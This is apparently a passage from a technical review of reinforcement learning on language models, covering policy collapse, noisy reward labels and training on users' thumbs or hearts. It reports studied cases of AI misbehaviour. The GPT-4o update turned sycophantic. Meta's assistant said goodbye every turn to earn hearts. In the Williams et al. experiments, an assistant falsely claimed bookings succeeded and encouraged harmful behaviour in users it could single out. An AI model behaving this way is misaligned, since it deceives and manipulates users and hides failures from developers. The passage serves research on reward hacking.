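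They attribute the collapse to the balance between the reward and two other terms, the KL penalty and an entropy term that encourages variety. When all attempts at a task earn the same reward, the advantages are zero, but the other two terms still change the policy. Measurements of the updates fit this explanation. The part due to the reward grew with the spread of rewards, while the part due to the other terms stayed about the same. Changing the KL penalty kept the policy near the reference model but didn't make its reasoning depend more on the input, so the penalty can't be relied on to fix this kind of collapse.

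Filtering out tasks with little spread in rewards helped, as it did in the earlier paper. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters trained with PPO, the highest success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. Gains were less than one percentage point on two mathematics tasks, where success was already above 92%.

Wrong labels would make this filter less reliable. If every attempt at a request succeeds, the correct rewards have zero variance and the filter drops the request. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the expected variance is 0.16, not far below the 0.25 for a request where half the attempts succeed, so the filter might keep the easy request. An experiment on FrozenLake found a similar effect, although it added randomness to the model's movements rather than to the rewards. Filtering clearly helped at up to 50% randomness but had no advantage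 at 80% to 100%.

Neither paper tested preference labels, so the collapses they report are evidence about the training method, not label noise. In a dialogue experiment, a control run with more reliable rewards would help separate the two causes. If that run also collapses, wrong labels can't be the only cause. The measured reward is also a clue, because it usually falls when training breaks down but keeps rising during reward hacking. Random label flips weaken the useful part of the reward relative to the KL penalty. If the explanation in *RAGEN-2* is right, this might bring on a collapse sooner, but the experiments didn't test it.

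### When users' reactions become the reward

A developer can train a model directly on users' approval, for example by rewarding replies that get a thumbs-up. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

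OpenAI said that its GPT-4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that its changes had weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In an earlier statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how users' interactions change over time.

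Adding a second reward can make the policy favor flattery even if the main reward model stays the same. Suppose the main reward model scores a flattering reply 1 point lower than an honest one, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it 3 points higher. If the developer adds the thumbs reward with weight w, the flattering reply gets the higher total reward once w exceeds one third. Zhao and colleagues capped the weight of users' reactions for a similar reason.

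The incident shows that approval can be a poor guide to what a developer wants, but not how much of the change came from the thumbs data. The Decoder reports that several adjustments combined to cause the problem and that ChatGPT's new memory feature made it worse. OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests didn't reveal the problem. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but the company had no specific test for excessive agreeableness. A consistent tendency to approve of flattering replies is a more likely cause than random misclicks, which would favour flattery and honesty about equally.

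Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, provide actual measurements. They worked on Meta's chatbot, whose users could attach a heart to a reply. Using a million examples with up to ten turns of history, they trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. All three used a KL penalty. The researchers measured the rate of hearts in a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. The change in helpfulness comes from a separate offline evaluation with the helpfulness reward model:

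| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

With the highest weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user typed gibberish. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

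This is also an error in credit assignment. If a traveller likes the plan at turn 4 but reacts with a heart to the farewell at turn 5, the label rewards the farewell. A policy trained on many such labels will learn to say goodbye more often, and may skip the budget question that made the plan possible. Training on the final reply with the earlier turns held fixed can't correct this, even though the reward model's input includes those turns.

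However, the goodbyes can't explain most of the increase in hearts. They became about 2 percentage points more common. If each was still twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would raise the total by only about 2%. Much of the other 26% probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers observed. Users may have liked that tone, so not all of the increase was necessarily reward hacking.

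The data also contained a lot of less harmful noise. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so a missing heart is very weak evidence about whether a user was satisfied. If all satisfied users had been equally likely to leave a heart, the missing ones would have weakened the signal without changing which replies ranked highest. But users tended to leave hearts on farewells, which did change the ranking.

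Before this training, the reward model's average scores for ten earlier assistants had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts they received. Han and colleagues hadn't trained those assistants to earn hearts, so the correlation couldn't establish what such training would do. The KL penalty they used didn't prevent the exploit in the live test, but they didn't vary its strength. They suggest counting the predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at every turn.

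In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately made users' approval unreliable. They trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users, and in every round they collected new conversations with the current policy and new ratings of them. In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted it. Over several rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. New ratings didn't stop this, because the users in each round couldn't see the failure either.

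In another setting, users talked to the assistant as a therapist, and the researchers varied how many of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% would, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. If all the relevant ratings from that 2% were wrong and all the others were right, the overall flip rate would be 2%. Random errors at that rate would reduce the signal by only 4%, but errors concentrated on users the policy can recognise reverse what it learns about those users.

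Williams and colleagues also had another model remove conversations in which it judged the assistant's behaviour harmful. In the booking task, the assistant then stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel given the weather. Mixing in data from existing safety datasets didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

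These experiments give good evidence about biased labels, but the simulated users may not resemble real ones, and the conversations had only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was so unstable that harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly beyond its level in the short conversations. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. If so, a more stable optimizer would also be better at exploiting any remaining errors in the reward.
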